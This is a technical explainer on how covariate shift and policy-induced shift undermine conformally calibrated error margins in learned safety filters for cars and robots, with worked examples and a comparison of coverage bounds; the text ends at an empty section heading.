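# Covariate shift and the calibrated error bounds of learned safety constraints

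## What is a learned safety constraint, and what does its calibrated bound promise?

A learned safety constraint is a rule, estimated from data, that tells a controller which states or actions to avoid. Engineers use such rules in robots, vehicles and other machines whose behaviour they cannot describe exactly. The state is the description of the machine and its surroundings that the controller receives as input, and the policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. A learned constraint is never exactly right, so it usually comes with an error bound. This is a number, set using recorded runs, that the true error should exceed only with some small probability. That probability is an average, so its meaning depends on what it is averaged over.

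### A car that keeps its distance

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, simulate a car that follows another one. The state has three components: the follower's position p, its speed v, and the gap z to the leader, which drives at a steady 15 m/s. The action u is the force on the follower. A simple reference policy pushes the follower towards 20 m/s, so left alone it would run into the car in front. The safety requirement is that the gap should be at least the distance the follower covers in one second. As a function of the state this is

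h(x) = z − (1 s) · v,

which is zero or positive exactly when the car is safe.

Such a function can serve as a control barrier function if the controller can always limit how fast its value falls. The usual limit is ḣ ≥ −γh, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks as h approaches zero, and at the boundary h may not fall at all. Integrating the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so a car that starts safe stays safe.

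A safety filter enforces the limit. It sits between the policy and the machine, passes the proposed action through if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does. The filter outputs the action u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to the constraint, where u_nom is the policy's proposed action. If the action enters the model linearly, this is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve at every control step.

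### How model error becomes a margin

To apply the limit, the filter needs ḣ, which depends on how the car responds to the action. The engineers don't know the true response, ẋ = f(x,u), so they fit a model f̂ to recorded trajectories. The model error is ε(x,u) = f(x,u) − f̂(x,u). In the simulated car, the model is bound to be somewhat wrong, because the true resistance to motion includes a term proportional to the square of the speed, which was not among the terms available for fitting.

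The standard remedy is to tighten the constraint. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, write the tightened condition as

⟨∇h(x), f̂(x,u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, that is, how strongly h changes as each component of the state changes.
- f̂(x,u) is the model's prediction of how fast the state will change under action u.
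- ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, so the whole first term is the predicted rate of change of h.
- γh(x) is the rate of decrease that the controller tolerates in state x.
- r is the margin, a number that should be at least as large as the model error ‖ε(x,u)‖. The factor ‖∇h(x)‖, the length of the gradient, converts an error in the predicted motion into the largest error it can cause in ḣ.

The true rate of change of h is the predicted rate plus ⟨∇h, ε⟩, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that extra term is at least −‖∇h‖‖ε‖. So whenever ‖ε‖ ≤ r, the reserve on the right-hand side covers the error and the real car satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh. The error only has to stay within r along the trajectory the system actually follows, not in every state. This makes it practical to estimate r from recorded runs, but it also makes r depend on the kind of runs that were recorded.

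For the car, Hsu and Tsukamoto obtained r = 0.102 for five-second runs and set γ = 2. The gradient of h with respect to (p, v, z) is (0, −1, 1), which has length √2, so the right-hand side is about 0.144. Suppose the follower is doing 20 m/s with a gap of 22 m, and the gap is closing at 5 m/s. Then h = 2, and the condition is −5 − a + 4 ≥ 0.144, where a is the acceleration that the model predicts. The car has to brake at 1.144 m/s² or harder; without the margin, 1 m/s² would be enough. With a gap of 30 m and the same speeds, the condition allows any acceleration up to nearly 15 m/s², so the filter doesn't change the policy's action.

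In simulations from 30 different starting states, the filter with the margin kept the car safe for the full five seconds, while the filter without it let h fall below zero. Thirty clean runs are more a demonstration than a test, though, because a controller that failed 5% of the time, the rate this one was designed for, would still complete thirty runs without a failure about one time in five.

An oversized margin makes the controller needlessly cautious or leaves it with no admissible action, as Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*. They work in discrete time, where the condition becomes h(f̂(x,u)) − c ≥ (1−γ)h(x), with f̂ now predicting the next state and γ between 0 and 1. Their margin c has to cover any shortfall of the observed h below its predicted value, so it has the same units as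 h and needs no gradient.

Some methods learn something other than the model of the machine. In *CP-NCBF*, Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a neural network as h. They train it to be non-negative on states they believe safe, to be negative on states they believe unsafe, and to fall slowly enough everywhere. They then measure how badly the network breaks these conditions and retrain it with a margin until the measured violation reaches zero. In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) learn to predict where other moving agents, such as pedestrians, will go. Their filter keeps the robot outside a circle around each predicted position. The circle's radius includes an allowance for prediction error, and this allowance corresponds to r.

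### Setting the bound by split conformal prediction

Classical robust control assumes that the size of the model error is known, whereas conformal prediction estimates it. Conformal prediction also guarantees how often the estimate holds, without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives a short recipe for the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a learned model of motion, the recipe is as follows.

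1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Choose a score, a number that measures how wrong the model was on one example (the literature calls it the nonconformity score). Here the natural choice is the size of the model error.
3. Compute the score for each of n held-out examples. These form the calibration set.
4. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the bound. Here α is the miscoverage allowed, and the brackets mean rounding up.

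The scores come from held-out data because a model's errors on its own training examples are usually smaller than its errors on new data. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rule gives 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the bound is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. The "+1" matters mostly when data are scarce. With n = 8 and the same α, the rule gives the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the only valid bound is infinity. A finite bound at this α requires at least nine examples.

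The proof relies on ranking the score of the next example, the 100th, together with the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 scores were equally likely to come in any order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest). It lies within the bound exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90 in 100. Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, Angelopoulos and Bates also give an upper limit on it of 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so the bound is only slightly looser than necessary.

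The condition that the examples could have come in any order is called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. The 90% guarantee depends on the calibration examples and the new one being exchangeable, not on the model's accuracy. A bad model produces large scores and gets a wide bound, but the guarantee still holds.

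Consecutive moments of a single drive fail the condition because each state is close to the one before it, and a shuffled drive would contain jumps that no car can make. Control engineers therefore often count a whole run as one example.

### Four kinds of coverage

Coverage is the probability that the true error lies within the bound. The term can refer to several different probabilities, and a system can have high coverage in one sense and low coverage in another.

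The ranking argument gives marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all inputs. Suppose that 90% of the calibration states are dry-road states, in which the bound holds 95% of the time, and the other 10% are wet-road states, in which it holds 45% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, as promised, even though the bound fails in 55% of wet-road states.

Marginal coverage is also an average over calibration sets, and an engineer has only one. The coverage for that set is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%. If the examples are independent and there are no ties, this number follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution over possible calibration sets, where k is the rank chosen as the bound. For n = 99 and k = 90, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so roughly one calibration set in six gives coverage below 87%.

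Guarding against an unlucky calibration set requires a higher-ranked score. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a guarantee that coverage is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. They replace α by ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) and take the ⌈(1−ᾱ)n⌉-th smallest score. For α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and n = 1000, this is the 939th score instead of the 901st. With the same α and δ, the formula gives no answer for n = 99 because ᾱ must be positive. But the formula is a loose approximation, and a direct calculation with the Beta distribution shows that the 95th of the 99 scores is enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the examples must be independent, not just exchangeable, because otherwise the quantile of the calibration scores may not approach the true quantile, however many scores there are.

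An operator would most like coverage at every state, wet or dry, near the boundary or far from it. When the states fall into a few groups, the operator can get this by computing a separate bound for each group from that group's own scores. When the state varies continuously, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can usefully achieve it without further assumptions. They take any state x and any outcome y, however absurd, and consider a distribution identical to the real one except that x now occurs with some tiny probability and then always produces y. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every state, whatever the distribution, must include y in its prediction at x with probability at least 90% under the altered distribution. But a calibration set of ordinary size will almost never contain the added point, so the method cannot distinguish the two distributions and must include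 y under the real one as well. Since y was arbitrary, the same holds for every outcome. For a numerical outcome, the prediction interval must therefore be infinitely long at least 90% of the time, which is no more informative than ignoring the data.

Safety depends on the whole trajectory, and a bound that holds at each step with probability 90% gives almost no assurance over a drive of 50 steps. If failures of the bound were independent, it would hold at every step in only about one drive in 200. Real errors cluster, so the proportion would be higher, but the per-step bound does not determine how much higher.

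Hsu and Tsukamoto cover a whole trajectory by defining the score as the largest model error anywhere along a run. Each calibration example is a complete run, and with probability 1 − α, the conformal bound then holds throughout a new run. Combined with the barrier condition, this gives a probability of at least 1 − α that the car stays safe for the whole run. The guarantee extends only to the horizon of the recordings, which is five seconds in their example. It also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that the filter breaks this exchangeability by changing the trajectories.

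The other way is to divide the allowed miscoverage among the time steps. Strawn and colleagues allot α/T to each of T steps, so the chance of a miss anywhere in the run is at most α, whether or not the misses are independent. Each step can then have its own bound, narrow for the near future and wide for the distant future, whereas a plain worst-error score gives a single bound for the whole run. This method needs more data. With α = 0.1 and 20 steps, each step's bound has to hold with probability 99.5%, and a finite bound at that level takes at least 199 calibration runs, compared with nine for the worst-error score. Their result also assumes that the robot does not alter how the other agents move, and that the filter respects the enlarged distances in operation, although it is a neural network trained to do so only approximately.

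### What covariate shift is, and what it is not

Let X stand for the input to the learned model, meaning the state together with the action where the model uses it, and Y for the outcome, meaning how the system in fact moves. The calibration examples come from a joint distribution with two factors: P_X, which fixes how often each input occurs, and P_{Y|X}, which fixes what follows from a given input. Covariate shift is the case in which deployment replaces P_X by a different distribution Q_X while P_{Y|X} stays as it was:

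calibration: (X, Y) ~ P_X × P_{Y|X}
deployment: (X, Y) ~ Q_X × P_{Y|X}, with Q_X ≠ P_X.

For example, suppose engineers calibrate a car's error bound in light traffic, and the car then drives in a crowded city. Short gaps and hard braking become more common, though any given combination of speed, gap and braking force has the same effect as before. This change alone can make the bound fail more often than α, because the bound is a quantile of the errors over the mix of states seen during calibration.

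A worn brake changes P_{Y|X}, which covariate shift leaves unchanged. At the same speed and gap, and with the same braking command, the car now slows down less. This can happen even if P_X stays the same, and it makes the old recordings out of date even for the most familiar state. Under covariate shift, the recordings remain correct about the states they contain, but they contain them in the wrong proportions or lack some states altogether.

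Whether a change is a covariate shift or a change in the relation depends partly on what the engineers include in the state. If the controller receives a measurement of road wetness, a rainy season is a covariate shift, because wet states become more frequent but behave as they did before. If it receives only speed and distance, the same rain appears as a change in the relation, because a given speed and braking force now lead to a longer stop than in the recordings. Similarly, if the controller receives brake pad thickness as an input, a worn brake is an unfamiliar state rather than a changed relation.

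## Why does the bound fail when the mix of states changes?

A calibrated bound uses one threshold for many kinds of state, and it doesn't hold equally often in all of them. Write q for the threshold and m(x) for the miss rate in state x, that is, the probability that the score there exceeds q. The miscoverage over a whole set of states is the average of these miss rates, weighted by how often each state occurs:

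calibration: miscoverage = average of m(X) when X ~ P_X
deployment: miscoverage = average of m(X) when X ~ Q_X

Under covariate shift, each input leads to the same outcomes as before, and the model and the threshold stay the same, so the function m doesn't change. Only the weights change. Conformal prediction picks q so that the average under P_X is at most α, but this doesn't restrict the average under Q_X.

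### Two regions, one threshold

Take the dry and wet roads again, and call them region A and region B. In calibration, region A made up 90% of the states and had a miss rate of 5%, while region B made up 10% and had a miss rate of 55%, so the total miscoverage was 4.5% + 5.5% = 10%. Now the car moves to a rainier place, where half of the states are wet. The miscoverage becomes

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.025 + 0.275 = 0.30.

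The bound fails at three times the calibrated rate, although the model, the threshold and the tyres' grip on each surface are unchanged. If b is the share of wet states, the miscoverage is 0.05 + 0.5b, so each increase of ten percentage points in b adds five percentage points of miscoverage.

Region B already produced more than half of the misses during calibration, although it made up only a tenth of the states. An engineer who looked only at the total would miss this, and a fresh test on more recordings of the same kind would again show 10% miscoverage. A larger calibration set doesn't help either, because as n grows, q settles at the 90% quantile of the calibration mix and miscoverage in the rainy place settles at 30%. Choosing a slightly higher-ranked score to guard against an unlucky calibration set corrects for sampling error, not for a change in the mix of states.

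The bound can fail because the same cutoff applies to regions whose errors differ. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that conformal prediction chooses the cutoff from the scores of all calibration examples, even those far from the new state, and that coverage can fail locally when the scores are distributed very differently in different regions. The same reasoning applies when each example is a whole run and the regions are kinds of run, such as dry drives and wet drives.

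### How much coverage can a shift cost?

Engineers seldom know the miss rate of each region, so a limit that depends only on the size of the shift would be useful. The usual measure of size is the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If only the shares of the regions change, and the states within each region keep their old proportions, d is half the sum of the changes in the shares. In the example,

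d = ½ (|0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1|) = 0.4.

"The error exceeds the threshold" is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most d. This gives the general limit

coverage in deployment ≥ 1 − α − d.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) connects this limit to a classical fact about hypothesis tests. If a test wrongly rejects with probability at most α on data from one distribution, it rejects with probability at most α + d on data from another distribution at distance d. Conformal prediction is equivalent to a test of this kind, in which an outcome outside the bound counts as a rejection. The limit holds for a calibration set of any size, because only the new example comes from a different distribution. Under covariate shift, d depends only on the inputs, because outcomes depend on inputs as before.

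For the two regions, the limit guarantees a coverage of at least 0.5, and the actual coverage is 0.7. The shift moved 0.4 of the probability from region A, where the miss rate is 5%, to region B, where it is 55%, so coverage fell by 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.2. It would have fallen by the full 0.4 if the bound had never failed in region A and always failed in region B. Those rates would also have given a total miss rate of 10% during calibration, so an engineer who knows only the total can't rule them out.

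A more general result comes from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. Let R be the list of all n + 1 scores, with the new example last, and let Rⁱ be the same list after the i-th calibration example and the new one have traded places. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n+1)) · Σ d_TV(R, Rⁱ),

where d_TV is the total variation distance and the sum runs over the n calibration examples. The result assumes nothing about how the examples arose. They may depend on one another, drift over time, or follow a changed relation between input and outcome. If they are exchangeable, trading places makes no difference to the distribution, every term is zero, and the usual guarantee returns.

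When the examples are independent and each calibration example comes from a distribution at distance d from the new one, each term is at most 2d − d². This is because two draws, one from each distribution, can be matched so that they agree with probability 1 − d. A swap changes two positions in the list, so both agree with probability (1 − d)², and at least one disagrees with probability 2d − d². For d = 0.4 this is 0.64, so the guaranteed coverage is only 0.26 even with a large calibration set. The simpler limit is therefore better for a plain covariate shift. The general result is more useful when the recordings differ from one another. If half of them came from the rainy place, their terms would be zero, and the largest possible loss would fall from 0.64 to 0.32.

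Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, apply the same result to a learned safety constraint. A person watches a robot's runs and stops each one when it first becomes unsafe. The N states at which the person stopped a run serve as the calibration data. In its simplest form, the learned constraint marks as suspect every state within a distance r of a recorded unsafe state. The method computes the distance from each recorded unsafe state to its nearest neighbour among the others, and r is a conformal quantile of those distances. Without a shift, a new unsafe state falls inside the suspect region with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε has the role of α. If new unsafe states come from a distribution at distance d from the recorded ones, the theorem becomes

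coverage ≥ 1 − ε − (N/(N+1)) · (2d − d²).

The limit 1 − ε − d also applies here because only the new state comes from a changed distribution. This limit is tighter unless d is close to 1 or N is very small. A second theorem by Feldman and colleagues makes d easier to estimate when the unsafe states are a mixture of several kinds, such as collisions with different obstacles, and only the frequencies of the kinds change. In that case, d is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in frequency, so the engineer doesn't have to know how the states are distributed within each kind.

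The next table applies both limits to the two regions, with α = 0.1 and a large calibration set.

| Share of region B in deployment | Distance d | Actual miscoverage | Limit α + d | Limit α + 2d − d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 5% | 20% | 29% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 20% | 30% | 46% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 30% | 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 55% | 100% | 100% |

An operator with a reliable upper limit on d could widen the bound in advance, but in most rows of the table that limit would exceed the entire 10% error allowance.

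### Shifts that cost little or nothing

In the first row of the table, the shift lowers the miscoverage. When a car no longer drives on wet roads, its bound fails 5% of the time instead of 10%. The margin is then larger than it needs to be, so the car brakes earlier than necessary.

Total variation distance measures only the size of a shift, so a harmful shift and a harmless one can have the same distance. Barber and colleagues also prove an upper limit on coverage that nearly mirrors the lower one, and note that without further assumptions nobody can predict whether coverage will be too high or too low. Under covariate shift, coverage falls if the states that become more common have miss rates above the calibration average, and rises if their miss rates are below it.

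A shift also does no harm if the score has the same distribution in every state, because the miss rate m(x) is then the same everywhere and every mix of states gives the same average. The bound still holds if m(x) varies but is at most α in each state, so coverage at every state implies coverage under every covariate shift, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note. Coverage at every state is much harder to obtain than coverage under one particular shift.

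Other shifts affect only features unrelated to the error. Suppose the car's model is wrong only about air resistance, which depends on speed. Engineers calibrate the bound on the first kilometre of a straight road, and the car later drives on the tenth kilometre at the same speeds and gaps. Position is part of the state, so the old and new states don't overlap. The distance d is therefore 1, and the simple limit guarantees nothing. But the scores have the same distribution as before, so the bound loses no coverage.

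This is why Barber and colleagues state their result in terms of the scores. The distance between two score distributions is never larger than the distance between the data distributions that produced them, and it can be far smaller when the drift is in features the model doesn't use. For the two regions, the distance between the old and new score distributions is between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on how much the dry-road and wet-road scores overlap.

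Engineers can use this when they design a constraint. Feldman and colleagues suggest computing the suspect region from a reduced description of the state. A region based on position alone, for example, is unaffected by changes in velocity. But the reduced description may omit information that separates safe states from unsafe ones, in which case the region grows and triggers many false alarms. Their limit also depends only on the states in which the robot becomes unsafe, so it still holds when the starting positions change, as long as the robot becomes unsafe in the same places and proportions.

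### States that the calibration data do not contain

So far, every state in deployment has belonged to a region with at least some calibration examples. Now add a region C that the recordings lack entirely, such as icy roads. If icy states make up a share c of deployment, and the other states keep their calibration proportions, the miscoverage is

(1 − c) × 0.10 + c × m_C,

where m_C is the miss rate on ice. The calibration data contain no information about m_C, which could be anything from 0 to 1. With c = 0.2, the miscoverage lies between 8% and 28%, and more recordings of dry and wet roads would not narrow this range. With c = 1, the range runs from 0 to 100%.

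Region B is easier to deal with because 10% of the calibration states come from it, and they show how large the errors on wet roads are. An engineer only has to give those errors more weight to match the new conditions. Reweighting cannot help in region C, which has no calibration states, so the likelihood ratio (how much more probable an input is in deployment than in calibration) is infinite there. The engineer then has to collect new data, assume that errors on ice resemble errors elsewhere, or keep the car off the ice.

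Calibration data is likely to contain few examples of the states where the bound matters most, because the drivers who record it avoid near-collisions. A model fitted to few examples of a manoeuvre also tends to predict it badly, so the errors can be largest in these same states.

### Measured losses

The best-known early measurements come from image classification. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a network's stated confidence still matched its accuracy after the inputs had changed. One of the methods tested, temperature scaling, adjusts the confidence by a single number fitted to held-out data. It resembles a conformal threshold, which is also a single number chosen on unshifted examples.

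In one study, researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, without changing any image's true class. For each of the 80 distorted test sets, they computed the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With no correction, the median gap was 12.7 percentage points, and in the worst quarter of the test sets it was at least 28.8. Temperature scaling reduced these figures to 4.9 and 18, and averaging ten separately trained networks reduced them to 3.7 and 11.

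Recalibration on unshifted data could even widen the gap. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the input categories in a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, the median gap was 11.3 points with temperature scaling and 9.7 without it. Across all their experiments, the uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used. Most methods were also highly confident about images of a kind the network had never seen, such as letters shown to a network trained on handwritten digits.

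These results are about older networks, and a gap between confidence and accuracy is different from miscoverage. The held-out data also contained no distorted images, so those images resemble region C more than region B. Other experiments have found drops in coverage itself. Barber and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target on records of electricity use in Australia, and coverage was far below 90% for a substantial stretch of time, though the relation between input and outcome may also have changed. In a test by Tibshirani and colleagues on airfoil noise, a deliberate covariate shift lowered average coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%.

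Feldman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a learned safety constraint. In their simulation, a quadcopter crosses a room with four pillars that its planner doesn't know about. Collisions involve the upper pillars when it starts in the upper half of the room and the lower pillars when it starts in the lower half. The researchers built three warning systems, each from 25 collisions and with a permitted miss rate of 5%. None of the recorded flights started in the upper half for the first system, a quarter did for the second, and half did for the third. They then tested each system on five mixes of starting positions, from all lower to all upper, with 100 test flights and ten repetitions of the fitting.

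The two systems whose data included both kinds of collision kept a miss rate near 5% in every mix. The system whose data included only lower starts missed significantly more collisions as upper starts became common, and its miss rate came fairly close to the theoretical limit. In this experiment, leaving one kind of failure out of the data completely raised the miss rate, while a moderate change in proportions had very little effect.

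The choice of threshold probably explains part of this robustness. With 25 recorded collisions and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the conformal rule selects the largest of the 25 nearest-neighbour distances. Collisions in the sparser group tend to lie farther apart, so the largest distance often comes from that group, and a threshold large enough for that group is more than large enough for the other. A threshold at the 90th percentile of a big calibration set does not protect a region with 10% of the states in this way. The experiment is small, covers one simulated room, and tests a region learned from collisions instead of a learned model of motion, so its mild result may not carry over to the margin in a safety filter.

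### When does a failed bound become an accident?

The bound fails when the model error exceeds the margin r. The safety proof then no longer applies, but the car may well remain safe.

An error larger than r does not always endanger the car, because the margin covers the worst direction of error. If the car slows down more than the model predicted, the error may exceed r and still make the car safer. The gap is also often larger than the filter requires, as it was at 30 m, and then even a large error matters little.

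Errors in the harmful direction also take effect gradually. Suppose the car brakes 3 m/s² less on a wet road than the model predicts. The margin of 0.144 absorbs a small part of this, so the true rate of change of the barrier function h satisfies ḣ ≥ −2h − 2.856 instead of ḣ ≥ −2h. As h falls, the filter commands harder braking, and if the brakes can deliver it, h cannot drop below −2.856/2, or about −1.4 m. The car therefore ends up at most 1.4 m inside the required gap, which is 15 m at 15 m/s. This violates the safety requirement but is far from a collision. If the brakes are already at their limit, the calculation no longer holds, and the gap can keep shrinking.

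For a warning system, the corollary to Feldman and colleagues' guarantee says that the probability of a run becoming unsafe without a warning is at most εβ, where ε bounds the miss rate (the share of unsafe runs that get no warning) and β is the probability that a run becomes unsafe. Suppose 2% of a policy's runs become unsafe and the system misses 10% of them, so that 0.2% of all runs become unsafe without a warning. A shift that raises the miss rate to 30% raises this figure to 0.6%. But heavier traffic or more rain can also make unsafe runs more common. If 10% of runs now become unsafe and the miss rate is still 30%, then 3% of all runs become unsafe without a warning. This is fifteen times the original figure, although the miss rate has only tripled.

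## How can the controller itself cause the shift?

The shifts so far have come from outside the controller, such as rain and heavier traffic. A safety filter also changes which states a machine visits, because it is designed to change the machine's actions. A policy-induced shift is a change in the visited states and actions caused by changing the policy or its safety filter. It can happen even when the road, weather and starting positions stay the same.

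A calibrated margin and the errors it has to cover depend on each other. Engineers set the margin r from the model's errors in recorded runs. The margin is part of the filter's constraint, so it helps determine the policy. The policy determines which states and actions occur, and the model's errors depend on those states and actions. The margin has to cover the errors made with the filter in place, but the engineers estimated it from runs without that filter. If they record new runs with the filter, they get a new margin, which changes the policy again.

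The shift can make the model's errors smaller or larger. A larger margin makes a car brake earlier and perhaps more gently, which reduces the errors if the model predicts gentle braking well. But if the filter commands harder braking than any recorded driver used, the errors may grow past the margin.

### A margin that makes every run unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example small enough to work out by hand. The state is a single number x, and the system is safe when x ≥ 0, so the barrier function is h(x) = x. The model and the truth are

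model: ẋ = u
truth: ẋ = −(1 + x)u.

A positive action raises x in the model but lowers it in reality. The size of the model error is (2 + x)|u|.

During calibration, the policy always outputs u = −0.3, and the starting state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The true motion is then ẋ = 0.3(1 + x), which gives x(t) = (1 + x(0))e^(0.3t) − 1. Every run moves away from the boundary and stays safe. The error grows with x, so it is largest at the end of the run. For runs of length T = 2, the largest error is

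0.3 · (1 + (1 + x(0)) · e^0.6),

which ranges from 0.85 for x(0) = 0 to 1.39 for x(0) = 1. With α = 0.1, the margin must cover 90% of the runs, which are those that start below 0.9. Putting x(0) = 0.9 into the formula gives r ≈ 1.34. This is the exact quantile, so an unlucky calibration set plays no part in what follows.

Now the engineers put this margin into the filter, with γ = 0.5. The gradient of h is 1, so the tightened constraint is

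u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34.

The policy still proposes −0.3, which violates the constraint for every x between 0 and 1. The filter therefore substitutes the closest admissible action, u = 1.34 − 0.5x. This action is positive, so in reality it pushes x down. A run that starts at x = 1 crosses zero at about t = 0.63, and all other runs cross it sooner.

| | Calibration policy | Filter with r = 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
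| Action at x = 0 | −0.3 | 1.34 |
| True ẋ at x = 0 | 0.3 | −1.34 |
| Size of model error at x = 0 | 0.6 | 2.68 |
| Largest error in a run | 0.85 to 1.39 | 2.68 to 2.73 |
| Runs that stay safe | all | none |

The state x = 0 shows why the margin fails. The constraint there is u ≥ r, so the filter outputs u = r, and the model error is (2 + 0) · r = 2r, twice the margin whatever its size. A larger margin only makes the filter push harder in the wrong direction. With no margin, the filter would output a negative action or zero, and every run would stay safe.

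Recalibration makes the problem worse. Recalibrating on runs with the filter gives a new margin of 2.73, and recalibrating again on runs with that margin raises it to about 6.6.

The example is artificial. In every recorded run, x rises while the model predicts that it will fall, and an engineer who plotted the two would discard the model. But conformal prediction doesn't require a good model, so the calibration procedure doesn't exclude this one. The example proves that a valid bound and a correct barrier condition can together produce an unsafe controller, but not how often this happens. In simulations by the same researchers, a margin calibrated once worked well for a pendulum but covered only 67% of runs in a maze, where the target was 90%, although every maze run stayed safe. Hsu and Tsukamoto's simulated car probably avoids the problem because its model can represent the effect of the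 force exactly, so unfamiliar braking adds little error.

### Covariate shift at one step, but not over a run

At a single time step, the example is a covariate shift because the new policy changes how often each input (x, u) occurs but does not change the outcome ẋ for that input. At x = 0 and u = 1.34, for instance, the true ẋ is −1.34 whichever policy produced the action.

It is an extreme covariate shift, though. Every recorded action was −0.3, while the filter's actions lie between 0.84 and 1.34 when x is between 0 and 1. The old and new inputs don't overlap, so the recordings provide little information about the new errors. It is also a covariate shift only if the input includes the action. If the input were x alone, the outcome at x = 0 would change from 0.3 to −1.34, so the relation between input and outcome would change.

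Over a whole run in the example, the input is the starting state x(0) and the score is the largest error in the run. Switching from the calibration policy to the filter leaves the distribution of starting states unchanged but changes the relation between starting state and score. A run from x(0) = 0.5 has a score of 1.12 under the calibration policy and 2.73 under the filter. This is the reverse of covariate shift, where the input distribution changes and the relation stays the same. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues make the score's dependence on the policy π explicit by writing it as s(x(0), π).

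A method that assumes covariate shift and reweights runs by their starting states would give every run the same weight and return the old margin of 1.34. Reweighting single steps satisfies the assumption if the old and new steps overlap, but it yields only a per-step bound. An engineer can also treat the entire sequence of states and actions as the input, which determines the score, so covariate shift holds again. The engineer must then calculate how much more probable each sequence is under the new policy than under the old one. This fails if the new policy produces sequences that the old one never could, and in the example no sequence can occur under both policies.

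Hsu and Tsukamoto avoid the question by assuming that the scores of old and new runs are exchangeable, while allowing the control input to differ between runs. This assumption would be reasonable if every run, including the new one, used a controller picked at random from the same collection. But the engineers can't include the final filter in that collection, because they need the recorded runs to compute its margin. Hsu and Tsukamoto mention weighting and online adaptation as remedies and leave the details to future work.

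### Compounding errors in imitation learning

The gap between one step and a whole run was already known in imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed it in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Their learner trains on states the expert visited, but once it drives by itself, its own actions determine which states it meets next. A small steering error can take the car to the edge of the road, where the expert never went, so the learner has no examples to copy.

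Suppose the learner makes a mistake in 1% of the expert's states. Over 50 steps among such states, it would make half a mistake on average. If the first mistake instead takes it to unfamiliar states, where it goes wrong at every remaining step, the average rises to about 11 mistakes. In general, if ε is the error rate on the expert's states and T is the number of steps, Ross and Bagnell show that the extra cost can grow in proportion to T²ε, rather than Tε as it would without a shift. This is a worst case, and a learner that soon returns to familiar states does much better.

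The right action in each state stays the same, so this too is a covariate shift at one step. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far.

A safety margin differs from this case in two ways. First, the filter changes which states the system visits even when it works as designed, so the shift doesn't require an initial mistake. Second, collecting new data from the current policy may not help, because the margin computed from those data changes the policy again.

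### When other agents react

A policy can also cause a shift by changing how others behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that stays outside a calibrated radius around a pedestrian's predicted path. The pedestrian's next position depends on their own state and intentions and on the car's state and action. For example, a pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait if the car accelerates.

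Suppose engineers start with a cautious radius of 2 m, find that pedestrians stay well within it, and choose a smaller one based on those observations. The car can now pass closer or faster, so pedestrians may react differently than they did around the more cautious car. The choice of radius thus depends on behavior that the radius itself may change. This circular dependence exists even if the engineers know the car's own dynamics perfectly. Strawn and colleagues' guarantee applies only under the assumption that there is no such dependence.

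An accelerating car is an unfamiliar input to a predictor that receives the car's state and action, so the change is a covariate shift. If the predictor receives only the pedestrian's past positions, the relation between those positions and the pedestrian's future motion has changed.

### Feedback covariate shift

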